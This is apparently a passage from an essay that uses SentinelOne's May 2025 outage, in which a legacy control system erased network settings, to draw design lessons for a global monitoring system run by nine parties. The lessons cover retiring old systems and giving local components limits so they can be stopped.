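An old system kept in reserve can still do harm. SentinelOne (2025), which sells security software similar to CrowdStrike's, describes a failure that happened while it was retiring a control system. On 29 May 2025, somebody created a new account, which triggered the old system. It wrongly flagged the network settings as incorrect and replaced them with an empty list. Customers could not log in to their security consoles for about six and a half hours.

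Recovery was slow partly because some services ran on the old architecture and others on the new, and engineers had to restore some settings by hand. The company responded by looking for anything else that could trigger the old control code and by speeding up the move to the new architecture. The lesson for a global monitor is to remove the old system's power to change anything before the new one takes over, and to restore that power only if the operators decide to return to the old system.

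Running the old and new systems in parallel would not reveal a mistake that both make. If the new system were trained on the old one's past decisions, it might learn to miss the same plotters. Replacing the system also leaves the old rules and records in place unless somebody changes or deletes them.

Customers' computers stayed protected throughout because the SentinelOne software on them could keep detecting and blocking attacks without contact with the centre. A global monitor built the same way would survive a failure at its centre, but it would be harder to stop, because the local parts would keep working after the nine parties had switched the centre off. Each local part would therefore need its own limit, such as a key that let it hold a suspicious DNA order for a few days without instructions but never send the police.
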